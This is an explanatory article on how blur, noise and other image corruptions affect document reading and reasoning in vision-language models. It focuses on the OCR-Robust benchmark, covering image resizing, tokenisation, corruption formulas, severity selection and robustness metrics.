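# How blur, noise and other image corruption affect document reading and reasoning in vision-language models

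## How a vision-language model reads a document

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a picture of a receipt and the question "What did the bread cost?", it writes a price. People also ask VLMs about forms, charts and tables. Answering any of these questions depends on optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of text in an image into machine-readable characters.

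Many document images are of poor quality. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) give the examples of pages photographed under uneven lighting and receipts that have crumpled and faded. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, applies controlled damage to clean document images and counts the answers that go wrong. The effect of the damage depends partly on how the model processes the image, because even an undamaged page can lose detail during processing.

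### From pixels to an answer

A scanner set to 300 dots per inch turns a supermarket receipt 80 millimetres wide and 240 millimetres long into an image of 945 × 2,835 pixels. A capital letter two millimetres tall is about 24 pixels high in that image.

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that every VLM first fits the image to a pixel budget, resizing it if necessary. This limits processing time and cost, because a larger image produces more tokens, the units that a language model processes. The limits differ between vendors and between generations of one vendor's models. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude models use the largest image size at which neither side exceeds a maximum length and the token count stays within a budget. The limits are 1,568 pixels per side and 1,568 tokens on the standard tier, and 2,576 pixels per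 side and 4,784 tokens on the high-resolution tier (Claude 4.7 and later). For GPT-5.1, one of the models in OCR-Robust, OpenAI's documentation requires the image to fit in a square of 2,048 pixels, with its shorter side no longer than 768. The newer GPT-6 Astra keeps all but extremely large images at full size by default and rejects those that are still too large. These rules give the following sizes for the receipt.

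| Model | Receipt after resizing (pixels) | Height of a 24-pixel capital |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 523 × 1,568 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 683 × 2,048 | 17 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 859 × 2,576 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 945 × 2,835 | 24 |

A full page can shrink more than a receipt. At 300 dots per inch, an A4 page measures 2,481 × 3,507 pixels and its 12-point characters are 30 to 35 pixels high, according to *Index-Preserving Lightweight Token Pruning for Efficient Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Claude's standard tier would reduce those characters to between 11 and 13 pixels. Google's Gemini models instead work from a token count, and Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of about 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, observed that this count hardly changes between small and huge images,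 so each token covers a larger area of the image on a larger page.

Current models can still read letters 13 pixels high, at least when the print is crisp. Vohra and Xu showed seven models five-character codes in black on a white label and measured the letter height at which each model read half of them correctly. On their smallest image, that height was 6 pixels or less for every model. Anyone who needs a correct total needs higher accuracy than that, and a faded receipt is harder to read than a printed label. But the comparison suggests that shrinking an ordinary clean scan mostly reduces its margin of legibility without making it unreadable. Blur or noise in the scan reduces the same margin.

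The next steps are easiest to follow in Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba that also appears in OCR-Robust. Its vision encoder, a neural network for images, works on small squares called patches, 16 pixels on a side. At full size the receipt yields roughly 10,500 of them. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch in the context of the patches around it. A smaller network, the merger, then compresses every block of 2 × 2 vectors into a single visual token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the resulting count as a formula:

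visual tokens = (height × width) / (16 × 16 × 4)

For the receipt, that comes to about 2,600 tokens, each covering a square of 32 × 32 pixels. A 24-pixel capital is smaller than that square, so one token may have to represent two neighbouring characters and the white space above them. A 3 differs from an 8 by a few dark pixels on the left side of the digit. That difference has to survive compression into a vector that also encodes everything else in the square.

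Other model families handle the image differently. Some earlier encoders accept only one fixed input size, usually a square, and the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) notes that this can discard the fine detail OCR requires. Others cut the image into tiles. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes a typical scheme, which uses up to twelve tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, at 256 tokens each, plus a shrunken copy of the whole image for overall context. A grid two tiles wide and six high would suit the receipt, with a tile border running down the middle, roughly where the item names end and the prices begin. The encoder processes each tile separately, and *A Survey on MLLM-based Visually Rich Document Understanding* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) warns that cutting the image this way can break the continuity of the text.

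Either resizing or tokenisation can make a model lose a digit, and the output doesn't show which one did. Ge and colleagues distinguish the two by taking a question that a model gets wrong on the whole image but right after a zoom, then enlarging the relevant region using only the pixels the model had already received. This adds no information but spreads the region over more tokens. If the model now answers correctly, it had received enough pixels, but the first pass had encoded them in too few tokens. If only a crop from the original image helps, resizing had most likely destroyed the detail. Ge and colleagues found both kinds of failure, in proportions that depend on how far the first pass shrinks the image.

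The last component, a language model, receives the visual tokens followed by the question and writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image tokens and the text so far. *Hawkeye* (2026) calls this arrangement the standard recipe. Qwen3-VL also sends features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, which gives those layers some access to lower-level visual detail. No pixels are lost at this stage, but the language model may still fail to use what the tokens contain. Because it is trained largely to predict the next token, it can produce a plausible price from faint visual evidence as fluently as from clear evidence.

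### Reading through a transcript

In an OCR+LLM pipeline, one model transcribes the image and a language model (LLM) answers from the transcript alone. Cheng and colleagues test a version in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text, which replaces the image in the prompt. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is itself a small VLM, so this kind of pipeline still loses information when it reads the image.

The designs differ in what information the language model has about an unclear character. Suppose a 3 on the receipt has half faded. The transcribing model must write something, and if it writes 8, the language model receives an 8 with no sign that the digit was unclear. An end-to-end VLM still has the vectors of the faded digit while it composes the answer, and could in principle use the other prices on the receipt to work out what the digit is. Whether models do this well is an empirical question.

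A plain transcript also omits anything that is not text, such as the height of a bar in a chart, and it may scramble the layout that ties a number to its column. Ding and colleagues note that errors accumulate in systems that rely on OCR tools, especially with handwriting and low-quality scans. They also note that end-to-end systems need high-resolution images to read small print, and that these images produce long sequences of visual tokens that the system then has to compress. Some systems pass both the transcript and the image to the language model.

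A practical advantage of pipelines is that a person can open the transcript and see which character was misread, whereas with an end-to-end model only the answer is visible. Neither design is obviously more reliable on a damaged page.

### Transcription, look-up and OCR reasoning

Suppose the receipt lists milk at 1.89, yoghurt at 2.35 and bread at 2.49, with a total of 6.73. A user can ask for three different things.

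- Transcription: "Write out all the text on this receipt." The correct output is the text itself, line by line.
- Look-up: "What did the bread cost?" The answer, 2.49, stands on the page, and the model has to find the right line and copy the number.
- OCR reasoning: "What did the milk and the yoghurt cost together?" The answer, 4.24, appears nowhere on the receipt. The model has to read two prices and add them. Asking which of two cells in a table holds the larger number is a task of the same kind.

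*OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of text-reading skills, similarly distinguishes between text recognition, questions whose answer appears directly in the image, and questions whose answer does not.

Whether a question needs a look-up or a calculation depends on the page as well as the wording. One sample prompt in OCR-Robust asks for the total amount on a receipt, which is a look-up if the receipt prints a total and an addition if it does not. Another asks for the percentage increase between two years on a chart, which takes two readings and a calculation unless the chart states the percentage.

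One misread character affects each task differently. If the model reads the yoghurt's 2.35 as 2.85, the transcription has one wrong character and the answer to the bread question is unaffected, but the sum for the dairy items comes out as 4.74 instead of 4.24.

### Corruption and attack

In this field, a corruption is a non-adversarial change to an image that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Examples include blur from a moving hand, noise from a cheap sensor, and lossy compression. Anthropic's *Vision* guide warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read. Because the correct answer must stay the same, there is a limit to how severe the damage can be. If nobody could recover a price from the image, a question about that price would no longer test reading.

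An adversarial attack also alters the image, but the attacker optimises the alteration to cause an error. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the image, *q* for the question and *y* for the correct answer. In a common form, the attacker searches for the change δ that solves

maximise Loss(*f*(*x* + δ, *q*), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the loss grows as the model's output moves away from *y*, and ε keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. A corruption involves no such search. The tester picks a type of damage and a strength, called the severity, and applies the same recipe whichever model will read the result. Random elements, such as the position of each speck of noise, do not depend on the model's answers either.

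A corruption test measures how well a model copes with accidental image damage from a camera or scanner, while an attack test measures what a deliberate attacker could achieve. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Resizing is neither corruption nor an attack, since it is part of how the model handles every large image, clean or damaged. Attackers can still exploit it, and Vohra and Xu cite work in which they do so in production systems.

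### Scoring an answer

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and clean accuracy is that share on uncorrupted images. The scoring rule determines which answers count as correct.

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually after normalisation. Cheng and colleagues convert the answer and the reference to lower case, remove most punctuation and tidy the spaces. If the two still differ and the question is not multiple choice, they ask another model, GPT-4o, whether both mean the same thing.

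Character error rate (CER), the usual score for transcription, is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text. It can exceed 100% when a model adds a lot of text that is not on the page.

Average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), a common metric for questions about documents, gives partial credit for near misses. To score each question, the edit distance between the model's answer and the reference answer is divided by the length of the longer one. The score is one minus this ratio, or zero if the ratio is at least 0.5. ANLS is the average score over all questions.

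These rules can give very different scores to the same mistake. Suppose a model is asked what the yoghurt cost and answers 2.85 instead of 2.35. Exact match gives zero, but ANLS gives 0.75 because only one character in four is wrong. If the task is to transcribe the line "YOGHURT 2.35", the same slip is one error in twelve characters, a CER of about 8%. A small drop in ANLS or rise in CER may therefore come with a much larger loss of usable answers, and figures from benchmarks with different rules are not directly comparable.

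Accuracy on clean scans does not show how close a model was to failing. Two VLMs may each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, although one receives the letters at 24 pixels and the other at 13, or one encodes each digit in more tokens than the other does. Because such models may score differently on damaged pages, researchers also measure retention, the fraction of a model's clean accuracy that remains under corruption.

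## How a controlled corruption test is built

To measure retention, a tester asks a model the same question about a clean image and one or more damaged copies. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) developed the design that OCR-Robust follows. The paper studied classifiers, models that name the object in a photograph. It applied 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Because the photographs are the same throughout, a fall in accuracy comes from the damage rather than from harder pictures.

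The 15 types belong to four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the damage from image to image where possible, so each photograph has its own fog pattern, for example. They also discouraged training on the test corruptions because, in earlier work, networks trained on one kind of blur had not generalized to others.

Some types are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for this by comparing each model with AlexNet, an older classifier:

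CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*c*, *s*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*c*, *s*)

Here *E*(*c*, *s*) is the share of wrong answers under corruption *c* at severity *s*. A corruption error (CE) of 0.8 means the model made 80% as many errors as AlexNet under that corruption. OCR-Robust instead compares each model's accuracy on corrupted images with its own accuracy on clean ones.

### What each corruption does to the pixels

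A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Most blurs replace each value *x*(*p*) with a weighted average of the values around it:

*x*′(*p*) = Σₖ *w*(*k*) · *x*(*p* + *k*), where the weights *w*(*k*) add up to 1

The set of weights, called the kernel, determines the type of blur. In Gaussian blur, the weights shrink with distance in every direction. Defocus blur gives equal weight to every pixel within a disk, which roughly imitates an out-of-focus lens. Motion blur averages pixels along a line to imitate a moving camera.

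If the 24-pixel capitals on the supermarket receipt have strokes three pixels wide, a seven-pixel motion blur at right angles to a stroke reduces its contrast with the paper to three sevenths of its original value and spreads the ink over a wider band. The same blur along the stroke changes little except at the stroke's ends. The damage to a letter therefore depends on the angle of the blur as well as its length.

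Glass blur moves pixels as well as averaging them. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, blurs the image slightly, swaps each pixel with a random neighbour a few pixels away, and blurs it again. OCR-Robust instead shifts pixels by amounts taken from smoothed random noise, then applies a Gaussian blur. Both versions make the edges of letters ragged.

Elastic deformation also moves pixels, but neighbouring pixels move together. Each pixel *p* in the new image takes its value from the point *p* + α · *d*(*p*) in the original, where *d* is a smoothed field of random displacements and α sets the strength. Letters stay fairly sharp but bend, and lines of text become wavy.

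Noise changes each value independently of its neighbours. The settings below are those in YAMLE's code for images of ordinary size.

- Gaussian noise adds a random amount from a bell curve, with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38.
- Shot noise imitates the randomness of light. It draws a random count with mean *c* · *x*(*p*) from a Poisson distribution and divides the count by *c*, which falls from 60 to 3 as severity rises. The variance is *x*(*p*)/*c*, so white paper becomes speckled while solid black ink stays black.
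- Impulse noise replaces between 3% and 27% of the values with the darkest or lightest possible value.

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. It then rounds the amount *F* of each pattern to a multiple of a step size *Q*:

*F*′ = *Q* · round(*F* / *Q*)

A lower quality setting means larger steps, so more small amounts round to zero. The sharp edges of letters depend on the fine patterns, which usually have the largest steps. Heavy compression leaves faint ripples around the text and visible borders between blocks.

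Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which turns each small square of pixels into a single tone. If each square is eight pixels wide, a capital letter 24 pixels tall is only three squares high.

OCR-Robust's "color shift" moves the red, green and blue channels by 3 to 5 pixels, each in its own random direction, rather than changing the hue. Large areas of one colour look the same afterwards, but the colours separate at every edge. A black letter on white paper becomes three overlapping letters in cyan, magenta and yellow, and stays black only where all three overlap. Strokes three pixels wide may not overlap at all.

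To simulate snow, YAMLE's code generates a layer of random noise, keeps the brightest specks, smears them into streaks, and adds them to a slightly whitened image. The white flakes cover parts of the scene in a photograph but are invisible against white paper, so on a typical document they matter only where they fall on ink and lighten or break a stroke.

### The images and questions in OCR-Robust

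OCR-Robust contains 812 questions in two parts. OCR1.0 has 482 questions on documents, scene text, receipts, handwriting and mathematics, and OCR2.0 has 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Cheng and colleagues took nearly all the material from existing datasets.

| Part | Material | Source dataset | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR1.0 | Mathematics problems | GSM8K, TheoremQA | 100 |
| OCR1.0 | Receipts | SROIE | 75 |
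| OCR1.0 | Chinese advertisements | MTWI | 63 |
| OCR1.0 | Scene text | TextVQA | 52 |
| OCR1.0 | English documents | DocVQA | 50 |
| OCR1.0 | Chinese documents | M6Doc | 42 |
| OCR1.0 | Infographics | InfographicVQA | 40 |
| OCR1.0 | Screenshots | Screen2Words | 30 |
| OCR1.0 | Handwriting | OCR-Reasoning | 30 |
| OCR2.0 | Charts | ChartQA | 150 |
| OCR2.0 | Tables | TableVQA-Bench | 100 |
| OCR2.0 | Geometry diagrams | GNS-260K | 80 |

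Cheng and colleagues kept the original questions and answers for OCR2.0, the infographics and the handwriting. To get a varied set of charts, they grouped the candidates into 150 clusters by visual similarity and took the chart nearest the centre of each.

Another 312 questions are new. For each image, one of three VLMs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5), picked at random, wrote a reasoning question and an answer. Two graduate students fluent in English and Chinese then checked that the answer was correct, that the image supported it and that the question required reading text. Both students reviewed a fifth of the samples, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect). GPT-5.2 is also one of the systems tested, so it answers some questions it wrote. This could inflate its clean accuracy, but it probably matters less for retention, which compares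 a model with itself.

The mathematics images are synthetic. GPT-4o wrote a visual setting for each problem, and an image generator drew the setting with the text in it. Cheng and colleagues then ran PaddleOCR on each image and regenerated or discarded it if less than 90% of the intended characters were recovered. Some "clean" images may therefore contain a few malformed characters. The main text describes the images as containing the context and the question, but the appendix also includes the answer. If the answer is visible, a model could read it instead of calculating it.

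Despite the human checks, GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly from the question text alone. In many of these cases, the text already contained the necessary numbers or the conditions of a geometry problem. In a few, the answer was easy to guess, such as the country Malaysia from the currency abbreviation "RM". Cheng and colleagues treat the remaining cases, about 10% of OCR1.0 and 5% of OCR2.0, as suspected contamination, meaning that the material may have been in the model's training data. Damaging the image doesn't affect answers that a model can give without it, so these questions make retention look somewhat better than it would if every question required reading the image.

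### Running the test

Each prompt consists of the image, the question, a hint about the answer's format (such as "Integer + %") and the instruction "Directly output the answer only, without any explanation." Most of the models therefore answer without showing any working, but the "thinking" models generate a chain of reasoning first. No prompt contains worked examples, and Cheng and colleagues did not train any of the models for the task.

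They estimate that GPT-4o, the fallback judge for answers that fail exact match, was needed for 15–20% of samples. They checked 367 of its verdicts by hand and found three inconsistent ones, which is a good result, though the sample is small. The benchmark covers 18 systems, and each answers 812 questions in 16 versions (one clean and 15 corrupted), for a total of almost 234,000 answers.

The 15 corrupted versions come from five corruptions at three severities.

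| Corruption | Setting | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | Radius of displacement (pixels) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Motion blur | Kernel size (pixels) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Elastic deformation | Strength α | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Color shift | Channel offset (pixels) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Snow | Intensity of the snow layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A fixed random seed for each sample makes the damage reproducible. Cheng and colleagues save the corrupted images as lossless PNGs so that compression adds no further damage. ImageNet-C's files, by contrast, are lightly compressed JPEGs.

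OCR-Robust uses the same corruption settings regardless of the size of the image or its text. A seven-pixel blur spans less than a third of the height of a 24-pixel capital letter but more than half the height of a 12-pixel one. The benchmark accepts images as small as 224 × 224 pixels, so the same setting can be mild on a large scan and severe on a small picture. The range of severities is also narrow. The strongest motion blur is only 40% longer than the weakest, whereas ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise is almost five times its weakest. OCR-Robust is therefore better suited to comparing models under moderate corruption than to finding the point at which reading fails.

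### Choosing five corruptions from eighteen

Cheng and colleagues chose the five corruptions in a pilot study. They applied 18 candidates to 100 questions from *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark* (2025), on which no model had scored above 50% when it was released. They tested six VLMs: GPT-5.2, InternVL3.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three versions of Qwen3-VL. The candidates included three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, fog, frost, snow, glare and a slight rotation, but not JPEG compression, which is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types.

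To make the candidates comparable, Cheng and colleagues matched their severities in the pilot using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes two images through a trained vision network and measures the distance between their internal features, on the theory that images with similar features look alike to people. Identical images have a distance of 0. For each candidate, the researchers searched for settings that placed the corrupted image at distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 from the clean one. The final benchmark uses the fixed settings in the table above, which only approximate those distances.

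They then gave each candidate three scores. Let *r*(*m*, *c*, *s*) be the retention of model *m* under corruption *c* at severity *s*, with *M* = 6 models and *S* = 4 severities.

Mean relative drop (MRD) is the average share of clean accuracy that the corruption removes:

MRD(*c*) = (1 / *MS*) Σₘ Σₛ [1 − *r*(*m*, *c*, *s*)]

Separability (SEP) is the average difference in retention between two models:

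SEP(*c*) = (1 / *S*) Σₛ [2 / (*M*(*M* − 1))] Σ_{*i*<*j*} |*r*(*i*, *c*, *s*) − *r*(*j*, *c*, *s*)|

Monotonicity (MON) is the share of steps up in severity at which accuracy does not rise:

MON(*c*) = 1 − [number of steps with *r*(*m*, *c*, *s* + 1) > *r*(*m*, *c*, *s*)] / [*M*(*S* − 1)]

A corruption with a high MRD is still not useful if it degrades every model equally, because it cannot rank them. The next table gives the scores of twelve candidates. Its last column shows how often each one was among the five selected when Cheng and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the 100 questions (bootstrapping).

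| Candidate | MRD | SEP | MON | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | 0.722 | excluded |
| **Glass blur** | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.667 | 85.6% |
| **Elastic deformation** | 0.310 | 0.211 | 0.889 | 98.4% |
| **Motion blur** | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.611 | 72.2% |
| Defocus blur | 0.269 | 0.207 | 0.778 | 28.7% |
| Zoom blur | 0.237 | 0.249 | 0.667 | 28.4% |
| **Color shift** | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.833 | 44.2% |
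| **Snow** | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.778 | 85.8% |
| Impulse noise | 0.140 | 0.184 | 0.722 | 22.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.119 | 0.205 | 0.611 | 4.7% |
| Shot noise | 0.091 | 0.253 | 0.667 | 16.4% |
| Frost | 0.020 | 0.174 | 0.722 | 1.8% |

Pixelation had the largest effect, but Cheng and colleagues dropped it because it made characters unrecognisable even at moderate severity. They chose the five in bold from the remaining candidates one at a time, favouring high scores and types of damage the set did not yet cover. They give no formula for weighing the scores against each other and accept that other sets of five might work equally well.

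The pilot is small enough for chance to affect its results. If a model answers 40 of the 100 clean questions correctly, each changed answer moves its retention by 2.5 percentage points. The effect is visible in the MON scores, where six models tested at four severities give 18 steps up in severity. Accuracy rose at two of these steps under elastic deformation and at seven under motion blur. Frost lowered accuracy by only 2% on average, yet retention under frost typically differed by 17 percentage points between two models. That is possible only if some models scored better with frost than without it, so at least part of what SEP measures here is probably luck.

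Bootstrapping tests whether a different draw of similar questions would have changed the selection. Elastic deformation is a safe choice by this test, but color shift was selected in fewer than half of the resamples. Cheng and colleagues included color shift to represent color damage, but it displaces the color channels, so it resembles the blurs and elastic deformation more than a faded or tinted page. Four of the five corruptions in OCR-Robust smear or move pixels, and the fifth, snow, covers them. None of the five adds noise, compresses the image or dims the whole page.

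The low scores for noise depend partly on LPIPS. Noise alters the whole page, including the blank paper, and all of that change counts towards the distance. Blur leaves blank paper unchanged, because the average of white pixels is white, so it has to damage the text more to reach the same distance. The pilot therefore supports only the conclusion that noise hurts these models less than blur when both change the overall look of the page by the same amount. Tests that set noise severity another way could rank it higher.

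### Why severities are hard to compare

Without a measure such as LPIPS, severity levels are just settings that a designer has put in order, so the third level of snow need not equal the third level of motion blur. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) examined how well such levels predict difficulty, using a much larger set of corruptions than OCR-Robust. The set has 49 types: 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven on-or-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in all. They tested 11 open models on samples from two general benchmarks: MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has exam-style questions from many subjects.

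On MMBench, glass blur at its lowest severity lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of 8.1 percentage points. JPEG compression at its highest severity, a quality setting of 20, lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 0.3 points and the InternVL3.5 models' scores by 0.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from the strongest setting of "upsample", which enlarges the image by interpolation. The ICML 2026 conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* extends the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reaches the same conclusion about severity.

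Even within one corruption type, higher severity did not always mean a larger loss. Saxena and colleagues checked whether the loss ever shrank from one severity level to the next for each pair of corruption and model. It did for 30% of pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and loss, which would be 1 if the loss always grew with severity, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

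Glass blur is the clearest exception. For the Qwen3-VL models, the loss fell from 7.0 points at low severity to 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. Saxena and colleagues list only one setting for it, the width of the blur. If the pixel displacement stayed constant, a wider blur may have smoothed over some of the raggedness that the displacement caused, making the image easier for the model even though it would look worse to a person.

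These results are strong evidence against treating "low" and "high" as a common scale across corruptions, but weaker evidence that severity is uninformative within one type. The correlation of 0.71 on MMBench is substantial, and the low figure for MMMU-Pro has another possible explanation. Removing the image entirely lowers accuracy on MMMU-Pro by only 12 points on average, compared with 47 on MMBench, so small random changes in the MMMU-Pro score can easily reverse the order of two severity levels.

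Neither benchmark consists of documents, and a blur that spares a large object can erase small print. The MMBench category closest to document reading, structured images with text, lost 4.8 points on average, the third-largest loss of any category. Tests also use the same names for different settings. OCR-Robust's longest motion blur has a kernel of 7 pixels. The middle setting in VLM-RobustBench is 9 pixels, and in YAMLE's code the kernels for ordinary images run from 21 to 41 pixels, although the weights taper towards the ends. "Severe motion blur" therefore means something different in each test, and comparing two studies requires the settings as well as the labels.

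### Several corruptions at once

A crumpled receipt in a blurry photograph has two kinds of damage. To find out whether such losses simply add up, Cheng and colleagues ran a further pilot with one model, GPT-5.1, on the 482 questions of OCR1.0. They applied five corruptions at medium severity, alone and in all ten pairs. Pixelation took the place of motion blur because it had a clearer effect on this model. For each pair they calculated a ratio:

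ratio = (loss under both corruptions together) / (sum of the losses under each alone)

A ratio of 1 means the loss from applying two corruptions together equals the sum of their separate losses. A higher ratio means the combined loss is larger than that sum. If a corruption raised the score when applied alone, its separate loss is counted as zero.

Cheng and colleagues report the ratios and the losses for pairs of corruptions. The losses for single corruptions, calculated from these by division, are about 4.6 points for color shift, 3.9 for snow, 2.7 for pixelation, and zero for glass blur and elastic deformation.

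| Pair | Sum of single losses (points) | Loss for the pair (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation + snow | 6.6 | 12.66 | 1.91 |
| Elastic + snow | 3.9 | 5.81 | 1.47 |
| Glass blur + pixelation | 2.7 | 3.32 | 1.23 |
| Glass blur + snow | 3.9 | 4.36 | 1.11 |
| Color shift + glass blur | 4.6 | 4.98 | 1.09 |
| Color shift + snow | 8.5 | 9.23 | 1.08 |
| Color shift + pixelation | 7.3 | 6.23 | 0.86 |
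| Color shift + elastic | 4.6 | 3.53 | 0.77 |
| Elastic + pixelation | 2.7 | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| Elastic + glass blur | 0 | 1.87 | undefined |

The 2.7-point loss for pixelation is surprisingly small, since Cheng and colleagues had excluded pixelation from the main benchmark because it made text unreadable. The two pilots used different questions and set severity differently, so pixelation may have been much milder here.

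Most of the ratios depend on a few answers. One question is worth 0.21 points, so GPT-5.1 answered about 13 fewer questions correctly with pixelation alone, but only nine fewer with pixelation and elastic deformation together. Bending the letters is unlikely to have helped the model read them. Its score without corruption also varied, from 60.58% in the main experiment to 61.62% in this one, a difference of five questions. If GPT-5.1 had missed four more questions with pixelation alone, the ratio for glass blur and pixelation would have been 0.94 instead of 1.23, and with four fewer it would have been 1.78.

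Pixelation with snow stands out more clearly. The two corruptions reduce the number of correct answers by a total of 32 when applied separately and by 61 when applied together, a ratio of about 1.9. Snow may remove parts of strokes that a model needs to recognise a blocky letter, and Cheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation. However, this pair is the most extreme of ten from a single model, and the ratio depends heavily on the clean score. With the clean score from the main experiment, it would be about 2.5.

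Combining three corruptions did not do proportionally more damage. Color shift and snow together lowered the score by 9.23 points, but by only 7.89 when Cheng and colleagues added either glass blur or elastic deformation. They suggest that the effects overlap, because a character that is already unreadable cannot become more so. Overlap could explain why a third corruption does no further damage, but not why the score improved. The improvement is about six questions, hardly more than the difference between the two clean runs.

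## How the loss is measured

OCR-Robust gives each model one accuracy on clean images and one under each of 15 conditions. A condition is one type of corruption at one severity. Cheng and colleagues summarise these accuracies in three scores. In the formulas, *A* is clean accuracy, *A*(*c*, *s*) is accuracy under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *N* is the number of conditions.

Relative Corruption Retention (RCR) is the mean retention over all conditions, with each value capped at 1:

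RCR = (1 / *N*) Σ min(*A*(*c*, *s*) / *A*, 1)

Worst-Case Retention (WCR) uses only the condition with the lowest accuracy:

WCR = min *A*(*c*, *s*) / *A*

The Corruption Robustness Index (CRI) combines both with clean accuracy, expressed as a fraction:

CRI = ∛(*A* × RCR × WCR)

Take an invented model with four conditions.

| Images | Accuracy | Retention | Retention, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | – | – |
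| Mild blur | 82% | 1.025 | 1 |
| Strong blur | 76% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Light snow | 72% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heavy snow | 56% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Its RCR is (1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.888 and its WCR is 0.70. Its CRI is ∛(0.80 × 0.888 × 0.70) = 0.792. The cap stops the small gain under mild blur from offsetting a loss elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues multiply the three factors rather than adding them so that high clean accuracy cannot make up for very poor retention.

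Because CRI multiplies its terms, it can fall when a model improves on clean pages and does no worse on damaged ones. *A* × WCR is the lowest accuracy under any condition, so CRI is the cube root of the product of that accuracy and RCR. If the developer raises the invented model's clean accuracy to 90% and its four other accuracies stay the same, RCR falls to 0.794, WCR falls to 0.622, and CRI falls from 0.792 to 0.763.

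### Other measures of robustness

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rate on each of 15 corruptions by AlexNet's, then average the results into a mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet error rates ranging from 56% for changed brightness to 92% for impulse noise. One extra percentage point of error therefore adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE under changed brightness as under impulse noise.

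A model can reach a low mCE just by being accurate on clean photographs. The relative form subtracts the clean error rate from both halves of the fraction:

Relative CE(*c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*c*, *s*) − *E*_clean] / Σₛ [*E*_AlexNet(*c*, *s*) − *E*_AlexNet,clean]

In an invented example, one corruption lowers classifier X's accuracy from 90% to 80% and classifier Y's from 50% to 42%. X has the better CE because its error rate on corrupted images is 20%, against 58% for Y. Y has the better relative CE because it loses 8 points, against 10 for X. X has the better retention because it keeps 0.89 of its clean accuracy, against 0.84 for Y.

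On ImageNet-C, the choice of measure determined whether newer models appeared more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE fell steadily as newer network designs appeared, but many of the newer models had a worse relative mCE than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, a much more accurate later design. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), suggested that it had declined.

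All these measures compare totals, so they cannot show whether a model gets the same questions right each time. Consistency is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every version of the same page. A model that scores 80% on each of five versions can have a consistency anywhere from 80%, if it misses the same questions every time, down to 0, if it misses a different fifth on each version. On WildDoc, a benchmark of photographed documents, *DocIntent* (2026) reports an average score of 68.5 for Qwen3.5-9B but a consistency of 49.7.

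Consistency also falls as a test adds versions. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each version of a question correctly, it has a 77% chance of getting five out of five right and a 44% chance of getting 16 out of 16. Consistency figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of versions.

The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) accounts for the model's confidence. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, along with Bench-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. They favoured questions on which three small models often changed their answers when the image was corrupted. They then tested 13 open models.

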